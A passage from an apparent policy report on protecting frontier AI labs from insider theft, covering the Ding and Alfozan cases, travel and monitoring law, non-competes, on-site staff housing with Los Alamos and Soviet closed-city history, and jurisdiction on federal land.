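In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions, which require proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence was insufficient to prove this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. The convictions for trade secret theft stand.

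On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions, reported in October, cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

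Ding was convicted of stealing trade secrets, but much of what is known about Google's controls comes from prosecutors. They said he never told Google about his roles at two Chinese companies: Rongshu, which had offered to make him its chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, which he founded. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at work.

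If that account is right, two controls failed because each depended on Ding's honesty. Google could learn of his second jobs only if he declared them or someone looked for them, and the door system recorded a card without confirming who held it. Export rules would not have helped either, because the deemed-export rule stopped applying to Ding when he became a permanent resident in 2021, before the uploads began.

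Google's monitoring of file transfers detected new uploads by Ding in December 2023 but had missed his earlier ones in 2022 and 2023, according to the March 2024 indictment. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any company files. He kept his access for another three weeks, until Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Google then suspended him, searched its stored logs and found the earlier uploads. By then he had booked a one-way flight to China for January 7, 2024. FBI agents searched his home on January 6.

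The logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody compared them with his travel, badge records and outside work in time to stop it. Google appears to have relied on his signed statement, the only evidence he controlled, when the first alert should have led to a search of his past activity.

The sentence is also weak support for deterrence. Chhabria went above the usual range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not reflect how serious the theft was. Lyons says some talent programs offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars, which is more than twice what Ding must pay.

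### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked on OpenAI's product team, with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage. The case has not reached trial, and no court has found that he did anything wrong.

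The complaint alleges that he hid a small recording device in an executive conference room, where OpenAI found it on September 30. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the room had no security camera at the time. Other cameras had allegedly recorded him near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to use it or attend meetings there. He also allegedly asked an internal tool about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

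If the allegations are true, OpenAI protected its executives' conversations less well than its files. An employee from an unrelated team could learn where important meetings took place and repeatedly approach the room without anyone stopping him. The company could have limited what he could learn from the tool, and a required escort or a camera would have made it harder to leave anything behind in the room.

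Several controls worked, according to prosecutors. OpenAI found the device within days, and existing footage helped connect it to Alfozan. The company then added a camera to the room, and it recorded him checking where the device had been. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder with his identification. OpenAI went to the FBI, whose agents arrested him on October 9, or October 8 by some accounts. Waiting gave investigators better evidence than confronting him immediately would have, but it also left a suspected eavesdropper inside the building for several more days.

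OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover what people said in the room, the most likely target of a hidden microphone.

Alfozan's purpose is unknown. The complaint does not allege that he spied for a foreign state, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, and that more serious charges might follow. They pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12 and to a Saudi military official who had paid for the flights of Alfozan's wife and son. His lawyers said that the official was a relative by marriage, that Alfozan's wife had left because of her visa, and that Alfozan was applying for US citizenship.

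Judge Alex Tse first held the suspect as a flight risk but later released him on a $1 million bond, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

### Notice and approval before travel

Both men had one-way tickets out of the country, and an employer cannot stop anyone from boarding a plane. The travel measures available to an employer or a state fall into four levels of strictness.

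| Degree | Who can impose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An employer, by contract | SenL-4 in the draft SL5 Standard |
| Approval | A government, as a condition of a clearance | SEAD 3 |
| Holding a passport | A court or state; some employers do it without clear authority | Reported at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company |
| Exit ban | A state | Reported for the founders of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up |

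Advance notice of a trip gives a company time to prepare the traveler. UK government guidance for contractors requires a security briefing before a trip to a country of special concern and forbids staff to carry company identification on private trips abroad. An AI company could also issue a clean laptop and suspend remote access to sensitive systems until the person returns. After a private trip, US contractors must report any contact with foreign intelligence and other suspicious events, according to DCSA's *SEAD3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting and Activities Checklist*. Reporting helps an honest person who had an odd conversation at a conference, but someone who went abroad to sell secrets will not disclose it.

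Requiring approval for travel is stricter than requiring only a report. Under SEAD 3, an agency can refuse permission for a trip that presents an unacceptable security risk, and travelers must report changes of itinerary within five business days of returning. A refusal does not stop someone from leaving the country, but people who travel anyway risk their clearance and usually their job, so the rule mainly deters those who want to keep both. A private company could make approval a condition of SenL-5 access, but in California it might have to defend punishing an employee for taking a lawful holiday.

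### Passports, exit bans and China's AI researchers

Physical limits on travel generally require the power of a court or a state. A US judge can take a defendant's passport as a condition of release. The State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Wartime Los Alamos also restricted residents' travel, but it was under military control. A US company has no such authority, and could face criminal charges if it locked up its researchers' passports to force them to keep working.

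The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. Officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal secrets or that another country would detain them, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive in 2018. The newspaper cited unnamed people and described the instruction as guidance rather than an outright ban.

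The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. Here the employer imposed the limit, though perhaps with official encouragement. China's passport law forbids organizations from withholding passports unlawfully, and the report identified no order that would have made doing so lawful.

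In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, Chinese authorities barred two founders of Manus from leaving China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. The founders could still travel within the country. The ban appears to have been imposed for that review, so it is weak evidence of a general exit ban on AI researchers.

Chinese law gives the state broad authority to ban people from leaving the country. The 2012 exit and entry law lets central government departments stop citizens whose departure might endanger national security or interests. The counter-espionage law, as amended in 2023, lets state security authorities bar people from leaving for a set period if they might cause serious harm after they leave. The state secrets law requires people who hold secrets to get approval for foreign travel. None of these laws mentions AI researchers, and the news reports do not say which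 one, if any, officials used, so the laws alone do not confirm that any particular restriction was lawful.

An exit ban can keep a person away from foreign recruiters, but it does not prevent messages, visits or theft inside the country. It also cuts researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad. Some may emigrate before they become important enough to restrict.

### Legal limits on monitoring

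A signed acknowledgment of monitoring does not let a US company watch everything, and the draft SL5 Standard leaves the limits in California and Illinois unresolved.

California's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees' data since January 2023. A large employer must tell staff what it collects and why, and must limit collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Logging every action on the weights is easy to defend under this test, but tracking a researcher's private social media because they have a work laptop is not. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, subject to exceptions that include some security uses. It is less clear how much of an insider-threat file a company could withhold from the person it concerns.

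From January 2027, further California rules apply to software that replaces human judgment in important employment decisions, including suspensions and dismissals. The rules could cover a company that lets a program cut off someone's access automatically. The company has a better case that they do not apply if a person reviews each alert and actually decides what to do.

California also requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. An employer worried about leaks therefore cannot secretly put microphones in meeting rooms. Cameras without sound raise fewer problems in corridors and data halls, but state law bans them in changing rooms and toilets.

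Illinois regulates the fingerprint and face scanners that would have stopped anyone else from using Ding's badge. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to explain in writing what data it collects, why and for how long, to get a written release from each person, and to publish a schedule for destroying the data. An employer may make the release a condition of the job.

Employees can sue without proving further injury, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A company that scanned 500 people at an Illinois office without valid releases could owe between $500,000 and $2.5 million. Until lawmakers changed the rule in 2024, each scan could count separately, so scanning them twice a day for 250 working days could in theory have cost $250 million, even for negligence. The law permits biometric doors, and proper paperwork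 costs little by comparison.

### After an employee leaves

California law is a bigger obstacle to the draft's restrictions on former SenL-5 staff. The state has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop people from working for a rival. Since 2024, state law has declared them void wherever the employee signed them and made it unlawful for an employer to include one in an employment contract. The main exceptions are for the sale of a business or the breakup of a partnership.

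A company can still forbid an employee to work for a competitor while employed, and the draft's SenL-3 rule on second jobs depends on this. The company can also enforce a promise to keep trade secrets after the employee leaves, but a breach is hard to prove when the secret is an idea. California courts have rejected the theory that a judge can keep someone out of a new job because they will inevitably use what they know. Federal trade secret law also bars courts from blocking a job merely because of what a person knows, and requires evidence of threatened misuse.

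Companies have more freedom to use non-competes outside California. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. AI research moves fast enough that some of their knowledge would be out of date after a year. But the company has to pay people who aren't working, and the researchers lose up to a year of their careers. Texas enforces reasonable non-competes, so a company might try to move sensitive staff to a data center there, though a former employee who returned to California could challenge the agreement under that state's 2024 law.

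If the draft confines SenL-5 to a few custodians, it also places these restrictions on the wrong people, because researchers at lower levels may know more that a rival can use. For those researchers, a company in California has to rely mainly on secrecy agreements, careful exit checks and incentives to stay.

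## Housing staff at or near the site

Rules on contacts and travel are easier to enforce when staff live where they work. Guards at the gate of a company town can see who leaves and who visits, while a company in San Francisco knows little about what its staff do after they go home. But companies have reasons other than secrecy for most of the housing they now build around AI sites.

### Remoteness, shift cover and secrecy

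| Reason for housing | Who has to live there | What meets the need | Limits on residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteness | Anyone who cannot commute | Rented rooms, trailers or a lodge | Ordinary house rules |
| Shift cover | Guards and technicians on duty or on call | A few rooms near the machines | Staying close by during a duty period |
| Secrecy | People who know the secrets, and usually their families | A fenced town with its own services | Passes, approved travel, few visitors |

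A site may have all three needs, but meeting one doesn't require the restrictions that go with another. For example, an electrician who sleeps in a lodge because the nearest motel is full doesn't need to be barred from having visitors.

Housing staff on site gives the employer more control. Residents meet fewer strangers, so a foreign intelligence officer has fewer chances to befriend them. Visitors have to give their names at a gate. If a machine fails at 3 a.m. and the repair needs a second custodian's approval, that custodian is minutes away.

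On-site or nearby housing also adds risks. Staff who dislike their jobs cannot get away from them in the evening, and they blame the employer for housing problems such as a leaking roof. Spouses may have to give up their own careers. Neighbors from different teams eat together and look after each other's children, which weakens need-to-know limits and makes people reluctant to report a friend. A town also needs cooks, teachers and doctors, so the employer has more people to vet.

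### Wartime Los Alamos

In November 1942 the US Army chose a mesa in New Mexico for the laboratory that would design the atomic bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973), an official account by an Army lieutenant who served there, describes isolation as perhaps the first requirement. The planners expected at most 300 people. By the end of 1946 about 10,000 lived on the site, and the military police detachment had grown to nearly 500, or about one for every 20 residents.

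The Army reserved civilian housing mainly for scientific staff of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. It expected most service workers to commute from Santa Fe and other towns. Key service staff could have a home until a scientist needed it, and Army officers with families knew they might have to leave at 30 days' notice. When professional staff arrived in large numbers, the Army moved several families of janitors and carpenters into cheaper new units. A senator asked whether the Army was discriminating against workers of Spanish ancestry, and the Army's own investigation concluded that it was not.

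The university assigned the housing until February 1946, when the Army took over. Rent rose with salary, from $5 a month for someone who earned up to $840 a year to $67 for someone who earned more than $6,000. Utility charges covered only a fifth to a third of the cost. The Army kept these charges low to attract staff and because it feared an increase would cause unrest.

Each extra family needed more water, power and service workers, so the Army kept the number of residents as low as it could. Truslow blames the resulting housing shortage for heavy turnover among service staff. The policy also meant outsiders came in every day. About 60 Native American women arrived by bus to work as maids, which freed scientists' wives to take jobs at the laboratory.

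Residents had to show passes at the gate and register their travel plans, according to Piccolo's *Guarding Science* (2022). The National Park Service's *Los Alamos* notes that everyone, including children, wore a badge. Residents needed permission from the Security Office for vacations and pleasure trips. Until the end of the war, they could not receive social visits, and employees' families could not live in any other town within 40 miles.

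The fence was nearly ten feet high but less impressive than the rules. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled holes in it big enough to walk through upright. To amuse himself, he repeatedly left through the gate and returned through a hole, until the sergeant noticed that he never came in through the gate.

Mail censorship at Los Alamos began in December 1943, and accounts of its origin differ. Truslow traces it to a false rumor that censors were already opening letters, which led the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, to approve censorship. According to McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote that the scientists had asked for it.

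Los Alamos residents handed in their letters unsealed. They could say that they were in New Mexico but not where, and they could not mention colleagues' names or professions, the number of people on the project, or any details of the work (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Mail Censorship*, 2018). Censors also read incoming letters, but Oppenheimer did not let them cut anything out, so they sent the recipient a note about any breach. Security staff reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Staff could still write and telephone under this monitoring, so AI Frontiers overstates their isolation when it claims that they had no communication with the outside world.

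In return, the government provided town services at Los Alamos. By 1946 the free school had more than 350 pupils and 31 teachers. Residents received free medical care on site, and the Army discouraged them from seeing outside doctors for security reasons. In June 1944 the hospital had made room for 24 beds, which were full most of the time, and roughly one in five married women was pregnant. The laboratory's governing board seriously considered hiring only single people. Residents could not vote in New Mexico's elections, but they elected an advisory town council that helped to secure playgrounds, laundries and lower rents for the smallest apartments.

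### Wartime Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb and grew to about 75,000 people by 1945. Most of its workers were operators, clerks and builders who did not know what the plants were for, so secrecy depended more on their ignorance than on the town's isolation. Guards checked passes at the gates, and residents aged 12 or over wore badges. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports some mail censorship, though it is less well documented than at Los Alamos.

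The Army hired the Roane-Anderson Company, a subsidiary of Turner Construction, to run the housing, buses and other services. Job and family size largely determined who got a house, and other residents lived in dormitories, trailers or plywood huts. Black workers had to live in segregated huts, and at first the authorities made Black married couples live apart. The town had schools, shops, a hospital and cinemas. Employees who left the project generally lost the right to live there.

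### Spies who lived inside the fence

Three people are known to have passed important secrets from Los Alamos during the war, in each case by meeting someone elsewhere.

| Person | Work | How the information got out |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team | Met the courier Harry Gold in Massachusetts in February 1945, and in Santa Fe that June and September |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, hired at 18 | Approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York in October 1944, and later met a courier in Albuquerque |
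| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Gave sketches to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, on leave in New York in January 1945, and met Gold in Albuquerque in June |

The site's rules left these routes open. Censors could not read papers a scientist carried in his pocket, and officials could approve a trip without knowing whom the traveler would meet. Greenglass's wife had taken an apartment in Albuquerque, well outside the 40-mile limit on families. Because residents could not have visitors, a couple in their position had an innocent reason to meet out of town.

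Life on the mesa also gave Fuchs good cover. He babysat for colleagues and lent his car to Feynman, whose wife was dying in Albuquerque. Truslow mentions Tuesday night conferences for all the university's staff members, where a scientist could learn about work well beyond his own group. Oppenheimer wanted this exchange because it helped solve problems faster, but it also helped the spies.

Isolation may still have slowed them down. Fuchs met Gold at least five times in New York in the first seven months of 1944. After Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August, Gold lost touch with him until February 1945, and the two met only three times during the almost two years Fuchs was based there. A move to any distant city might have had the same effect. But three meetings were enough for Fuchs to hand over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Such delays would hinder someone stealing model weights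 more than someone stealing training methods.

The controls may have prevented other leaks. The public did not learn what Los Alamos was for until August 1945, and no German spy is known to have worked there. But it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to housing, because Germany may never have seriously tried to spy on the site, newspapers were under wartime censorship, and the project also vetted staff and compartmentalized information.

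The number of successful spies is uncertain too. Hall's role became public only in 1995, and historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. The public did not learn until 2007 about George Koval, a Soviet agent who worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation safety officer. Truslow adds that staff settled many matters orally and destroyed some records to protect the project, so historians have fewer records to check.

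### Soviet and Russian closed cities

The Soviet Union built nuclear towns from the mid-1940s. Staff at Sarov designed weapons, and staff at Ozersk made plutonium. Official maps left the towns out, and residents used code names such as Arzamas-16, which was taken from the name of another town. In the early years many residents could not leave even for a holiday. Later they could come and go with a pass, but visiting relatives had to apply for a permit.

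Russia still has about 40 closed towns and territories, some nuclear and others military, governed by a 1992 law. Outsiders need a recognized reason to enter, such as work or close family, and foreigners also need approval from the security services. Generally, only people who live or work in a closed town may buy a home there, so residents can find it hard to sell and move away. People who retire can usually stay.

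The Soviet state compensated residents with higher pay, good schools and shops that stocked food rarely sold in other towns. Many came to value the fence because it kept out crime as well as spies. Some Los Alamos residents felt the same, and objected when the government decided to open the town's gates in 1957. computer.rip (2023), a blog, compares the assigned government housing in the two weapons towns but notes that the United States ended its closed cities, while Russia has only partly normalized its own.

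This bargain broke down after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the nuclear towns often received their money late or not at all. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after months of unpaid wages. The US government feared that scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, and from 1998 it funded civilian jobs in some of these towns. If the only employer in a closed town stops paying, many people who know secrets can have money problems at the same time.

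Few Western agents are known to have operated inside the Soviet nuclear towns, but most Russian security files are closed, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions worked. The restrictions could not hide the towns, because US spy planes and satellites photographed them. Secrecy also protected officials from blame. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at Ozersk in 1957, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

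In February 2018, Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear center in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The engineers had already passed the town's fence and the center's own checks. Controlling who lived in the town did not prevent the attempt, but security staff monitoring the computer reportedly caught the engineers when they tried to connect it to the internet.

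### Lodges for data center builders

The housing now going up around AI sites in the United States is mostly for the electricians, welders and pipefitters who build the data centers, not for model researchers. Most of these workers leave before a valuable model is on site. According to Bisnow, Brad Archer, chief executive of the lodge operator Target Hospitality, told investors that data center customers will pay for rooms close to the site because they want to finish on time.

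Target Hospitality's best-documented data center lodge is in Dickens County, Texas, where Galaxy Digital is turning a Bitcoin mine into a data center. The first contract was for 250 beds and $43 million. A second expansion raised capacity to 1,050 beds and minimum revenue to more than $130 million (Target Hospitality, 2026). If the lodge reaches its planned limit of 1,500 people, it will nearly double the county's population.

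The expansion alone guarantees the operator about $49 million for 400 beds over two years:

$49 million / (400 beds × 730 nights) = about $168 per bed per night

That price includes meals and services, and the customer pays it even if some beds are empty.

Larger projects are under way. Mann Publications' *Newswire Hospitality* describes a community for about 4,000 people at a data center campus in North Texas, for one of the five largest cloud companies. Target Hospitality (2026) said in a November results statement that since January it had won contracts worth more than $1.7 billion for over 10,000 beds. Its customers also build power plants and other infrastructure, so not all of those beds are for data centers.

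The lodges use amenities to attract workers. Butler Eagle's *AI ‘man camps’ offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes a lodge in Dickens County with grilled steaks, a gym and a golf simulator. At another lodge, near a Meta site in Louisiana, the cafeteria closes on Saturday nights to encourage workers to spend money in town, whereas wartime Los Alamos aimed to limit its staff's contact with nearby towns.

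House rules are about order and safety. Target Hospitality says on its website that it enforces a code of conduct and keeps its sites free of alcohol. But not every lodge can be alcohol-free, because the duties in its job advertisement *Recreation Supervisor* include running a beer garden. Another of its advertisements, *Gate Attendant I*, makes gate staff responsible for enforcing all camp rules.

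These attendants are private employees, not police. An operator can set conditions for a stay, turn away visitors and report a breach to a worker's employer. It cannot read residents' mail, forbid them to travel or punish them for talking about their work, although their employer may have made them sign a confidentiality agreement.

A developer might build a lodge for workers where homes are scarce. In Abilene, Texas, which already had a housing shortage, the Stargate data center project created 9,000 construction jobs. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* reports that average rent rose nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and that a local shelter began taking in families who had lost their homes. Residents blame the project, though the city's universities and air base also add to demand.

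Housing elsewhere can be much worse. In Glomfjord, Norway, a town of about 1,000 people, the developer Nscale brought in a 220-cabin barge that had once held detained migrants, according to Jalopnik's *Data Center Builder Puts Construction Workers In Barge*. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes squalid housing for migrant workers, one of whom worked on a Microsoft project and heard rats in his walls at night.

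### When the job ends

Construction companies that use Target Hospitality typically give workers free housing and meals while they are working. A worker who loses the job can therefore lose pay, housing and meals at once. At the Louisiana lodge, workers pay the operator themselves, often from a daily allowance, so the room is in their own name. However, the allowance still ends when the job does.

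How quickly a former worker has to leave staff housing depends on local law and the agreement they signed. A tenant usually has a right to notice and a court hearing, while a hotel guest has much less protection. A lodge resident may fall between the two. In California, an employer can start an eviction case as soon as the job that came with the housing has lawfully ended, but it generally needs a court order to remove someone who refuses to go.

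Tied housing also makes it harder to refuse an order, because a worker who is fired would lose a home as well as a job. Fear of losing the job alone can push workers to agree. An electrical tester at a Google site in Belgium told reporters McNamara and Daalder that he was on a week-by-week contract and agreed to a last-minute task because others had been fired for saying no. He suffered severe burns. Belgian labor inspectors found no wrongdoing, and his recruitment agency disputes the reporters' claims.

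At a restricted AI compute facility, this pressure would be a security problem as well as unfair. A custodian with a gambling debt is less likely to report it if doing so could make their children homeless. A suspended employee who has a week to move out has a new grievance and may have information to sell. The effect is worse for foreign staff on the H-1B, a common US work visa, who usually have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

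The Energy Department removes people from nuclear duties without cutting their pay. A company could similarly cancel a person's access at once but let the family keep its home for several months, or pay for an equivalent one elsewhere. Letting the family stay is much easier if the homes are outside the secure perimeter, because a suspended resident then needs no pass to get home.

### Whether researchers would move

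Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that a government project would eventually bring a few hundred leading AI researchers to a secure location. Such a site would limit their contact with outsiders, contact that the draft SL5 Standard does little to control.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if they were told to live in rural North Dakota. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force has made much the same point about living in the desert. Sella Nevo accepted that most staff would dislike such isolation, but his point that the strictest rules would affect only small groups partly answers this objection. It does not help protect training methods, because the researchers who know them are the people Ball expects to leave.

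Los Alamos is a poor guide to how many staff would accept living at or near the site. Scientists went there during a world war, when many believed they were racing Germany, and no private company was offering them the same work. By mid-1944 about half the residents were military, and the Army had assigned many of them there. Today's lodges show that skilled people will live in remote places for good money, with some data center electricians earning more than $150,000 a year. But those workers stay for one project and often leave their families at home, while a research campus would need people to stay for years.

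No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers what would persuade them to move, so estimates of how many would leave instead are guesses. Even a low refusal rate would hurt a company. If it had 500 researchers and one in 20 left, competitors could hire those 25 people.

Housing only the staff who cover shifts is far cheaper. A permanent bed for each of the 19 people who staff the two-person posts and escort a supplier's crew would cost about $1.2 million a year, at $168 a night. They could work two weeks on and two weeks off while keeping their homes and families elsewhere. A company could combine this with a secure office in a city where researchers already live, as the draft SL5 Standard allows.

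A government project that still wanted a campus could offer fixed terms of perhaps six months, with jobs for spouses and a guaranteed post afterwards. More researchers might agree to that than to an indefinite stay. But each group would go home knowing the project's latest methods, and the project could no longer control whom they met.

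## Law and policing on federal and military land

A government that wanted a secure campus for AI researchers would probably build it on land it already owned. On some federal land, the county sheriff cannot make an arrest and newer state labor laws do not apply, even though state law applies normally a mile away. The difference depends on how much jurisdiction the state gave up and the federal government accepted, often generations ago.

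### Ordinary private sites

On private land, a company that catches an intruder calls the local police, and a state prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. Its guards can order people to leave, but in most states they have little more power to arrest than any other citizen. An employee with a wage complaint can go to a state agency or a court, and state courts also handle divorces. The company can choose whom to admit and employ, but it cannot punish anyone for a crime.

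A company that runs a whole town has less freedom to exclude people. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile with houses, sewers and a business block, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. When a Jehovah's Witness handed out religious literature near the post office and refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass. The justices overturned the conviction, reasoning that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own benefit, the more the rights of its users limit his control. The dissenters objected that the ruling let someone stay on private land against the owner's will merely because she wanted to spread her religious views there.

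Marsh v. Alabama, which protected the distribution of religious literature in the company town of Chickasaw, would give little protection to people at a guarded AI site. Anyone could drive into Chickasaw from the highway, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the company could have closed the town to the public. Later decisions refused to extend the ruling to shopping malls. Marsh also concerned a criminal conviction, so it does not stop a private employer from firing someone over what they say.

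Labor law may help more. Employers can generally keep outside union organizers off their property, but in *Lechmere* (1992) the Supreme Court preserved an exception for workers who live in isolation on that property, as in logging and mining camps. A lodge for data center builders could qualify if organizers had no other reasonable way to reach the residents.

### Three kinds of federal land

Where the federal government only owns the land (proprietary jurisdiction), it is in much the same position as a private landowner, and state law still applies as long as it does not interfere with the federal use of the land. Under concurrent jurisdiction, the state and the federal government can each enforce their own criminal laws, so either may prosecute an assault. In an exclusive federal enclave, only the federal government can legislate. The state usually keeps just the right to serve court papers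 and warrants for matters that arose elsewhere, so that nobody can use the enclave to hide from a lawsuit. Some land has a mixed status, such as land where the state kept the power to tax.

Creating an enclave requires the state to consent to federal jurisdiction and the federal government to accept it. Since February 1940, the law has presumed that the federal government has not accepted jurisdiction unless it does so formally. New Mexico consented in advance through a 1912 statute covering any land the United States acquired there for its own purposes. The Secretary of War accepted jurisdiction in a letter to the governor in November 1943.

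This arrangement split the town of Los Alamos in two, as Justice Sadler explained for the New Mexico Supreme Court in *Arledge v. Mabry* (1948). One voting precinct covered 580 acres. The government had taken 407 of them from a private school by condemnation (compulsory purchase), and these became an enclave. The other 173 acres had been federal land since the United States took the region from Mexico in 1848. The government had not acquired them from anyone under the 1912 statute, so state law still applied there.

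Even the War Department got this wrong in August 1944, when the Secretary of War sent the governor a list that claimed exclusive jurisdiction over both parts. He had to correct it 17 days later. A company that leases federal land needs to check the same records for every parcel, because the fence may not follow the legal boundary.

The table shows who would usually handle four common problems.

| Problem | Federal ownership only | Shared jurisdiction | Exclusive enclave |
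|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass | Local police and state courts, or federal officers if a special federal trespass law applies | State or federal authorities | Federal officers and federal courts |
| Assault | Local police and state courts | State or federal authorities | Federal officers and federal courts |
| Wage claim | State labor agency, US Labor Department or a court | Usually the same | US Labor Department or a court, under federal law and some older state law |
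| Divorce | State courts | State courts | Usually state courts today, but not in New Mexico in 1949 |

State and local police generally cannot investigate or make arrests for crimes committed in an enclave under exclusive federal jurisdiction. Before opening, a remote data center in such an enclave would need federal officers nearby or an agreement giving local officers federal authority.

Wage claims are the most complicated of the four. Federal wage law applies everywhere, but in an enclave courts generally apply only the state civil law that was in force when the state gave up jurisdiction. Later state laws apply only if the state reserved the power to pass them or Congress has allowed them, as it has for some subjects. Sadler mentions a 1936 act that extended state workers' compensation to federal land, so an injured worker at Los Alamos could claim under New Mexico's scheme.

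### Votes and divorces at postwar Los Alamos

The Army handed Los Alamos to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the end of 1946. By 1948 about 8,000 people lived in the precinct, behind gates staffed by the Commission's armed guards. A contractor, the Zia Company, provided fire protection, water, power and garbage collection. A federal commissioner tried people for federal offenses in a building just outside the main gate. Neither side in the *Arledge* case knew of any state prosecution for a crime in the precinct.

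In June 1948 Los Alamos residents voted in a Democratic primary for a state judgeship. A recount put Danny Macpherson 78 votes ahead of R. F. Deacon Arledge, but Arledge would win if officials ignored the Los Alamos ballots. He asked the state Supreme Court to order them to do so, and it agreed. Justice Sadler held that people on the condemned land did not live "in New Mexico", as the state constitution required of voters.

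Residents of the old forest land were qualified to vote, but the court threw out their votes too because officials had put every polling place on the condemned land. The court considered this no different from holding the election in Colorado. One judge disagreed that the whole election was void.

The residents paid New Mexico's income, sales, gasoline and tobacco taxes, and put its license plates on their cars. Sadler replied that most of these arrangements rested on acts of Congress that returned particular powers to the state, and that New Mexico could not take back the rest without federal consent. Some residents might still be able to vote where they had lived before. He wrote that the court wished the others could vote too, but that only Congress could change their status. Members had introduced a bill to do so earlier that year, but a short special session ended before they could debate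 it.

Sibyl Chaney's divorce failed for the same reason. She and her husband had moved from Texas in December 1946, and she had lived at Los Alamos since January 1947. Her husband did not contest the case. State law required a year's residence in New Mexico, and Justice Lujan (1949), in *Chaney v. Chaney*, held that living on the condemned land did not count. Living on the old forest land presumably would have. Lujan quoted a Maryland court that had called such a gap unfortunate but left it to Congress to fix.

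Neither decision made the laboratory safer, and nobody in these cases argued that a vote or a divorce could expose a secret. The residents lost both rights because the government had taken complete legal control of the land, though it mainly needed to guard it.

In 1949 Congress returned jurisdiction over Los Alamos to New Mexico, which made it a county the same year. Residents could then use state courts and vote in state elections, even though the Atomic Energy Commission still owned the houses and did not open the gates until 1957. A government planning an AI campus could likewise control entry from the start without taking these rights from residents.

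### Enclave residents' votes today

People on other bases in New Mexico waited longer. In 1969 the state's Supreme Court still applied *Arledge* to residents of Sandia Base, a military site in Albuquerque, according to *Langdon v. Jaramillo* on NMOneSource, an online library of state law.

The US Supreme Court took the opposite view a year later in *Evans v. Cornman*. The case concerned residents of the Maryland grounds of the National Institutes of Health, a federal medical research campus. They had voted in the county for 15 years after the campus became an enclave in 1953, but in October 1968 the election board announced that it would remove them from the rolls. Justice Marshall (1970) held that this denied them the equal protection of the laws.

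Maryland had argued that they had too little stake in its elections. Marshall listed the ways in which state decisions affected them:

- They paid state income, gasoline, sales and use taxes.
- State unemployment and workers' compensation laws covered them.
- They registered their cars with the state and sent their children to its schools.
- They could use its courts for divorces and adoptions.
- Changes in state criminal law applied on the campus too.

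He thought that perhaps the most substantial difference was that only federal authorities could prosecute crimes on the campus, but that this did not justify taking away the vote. New Mexico's attorney general later advised that federal decisions had changed the rule in *Arledge*, according to an opinion on NMOneSource.

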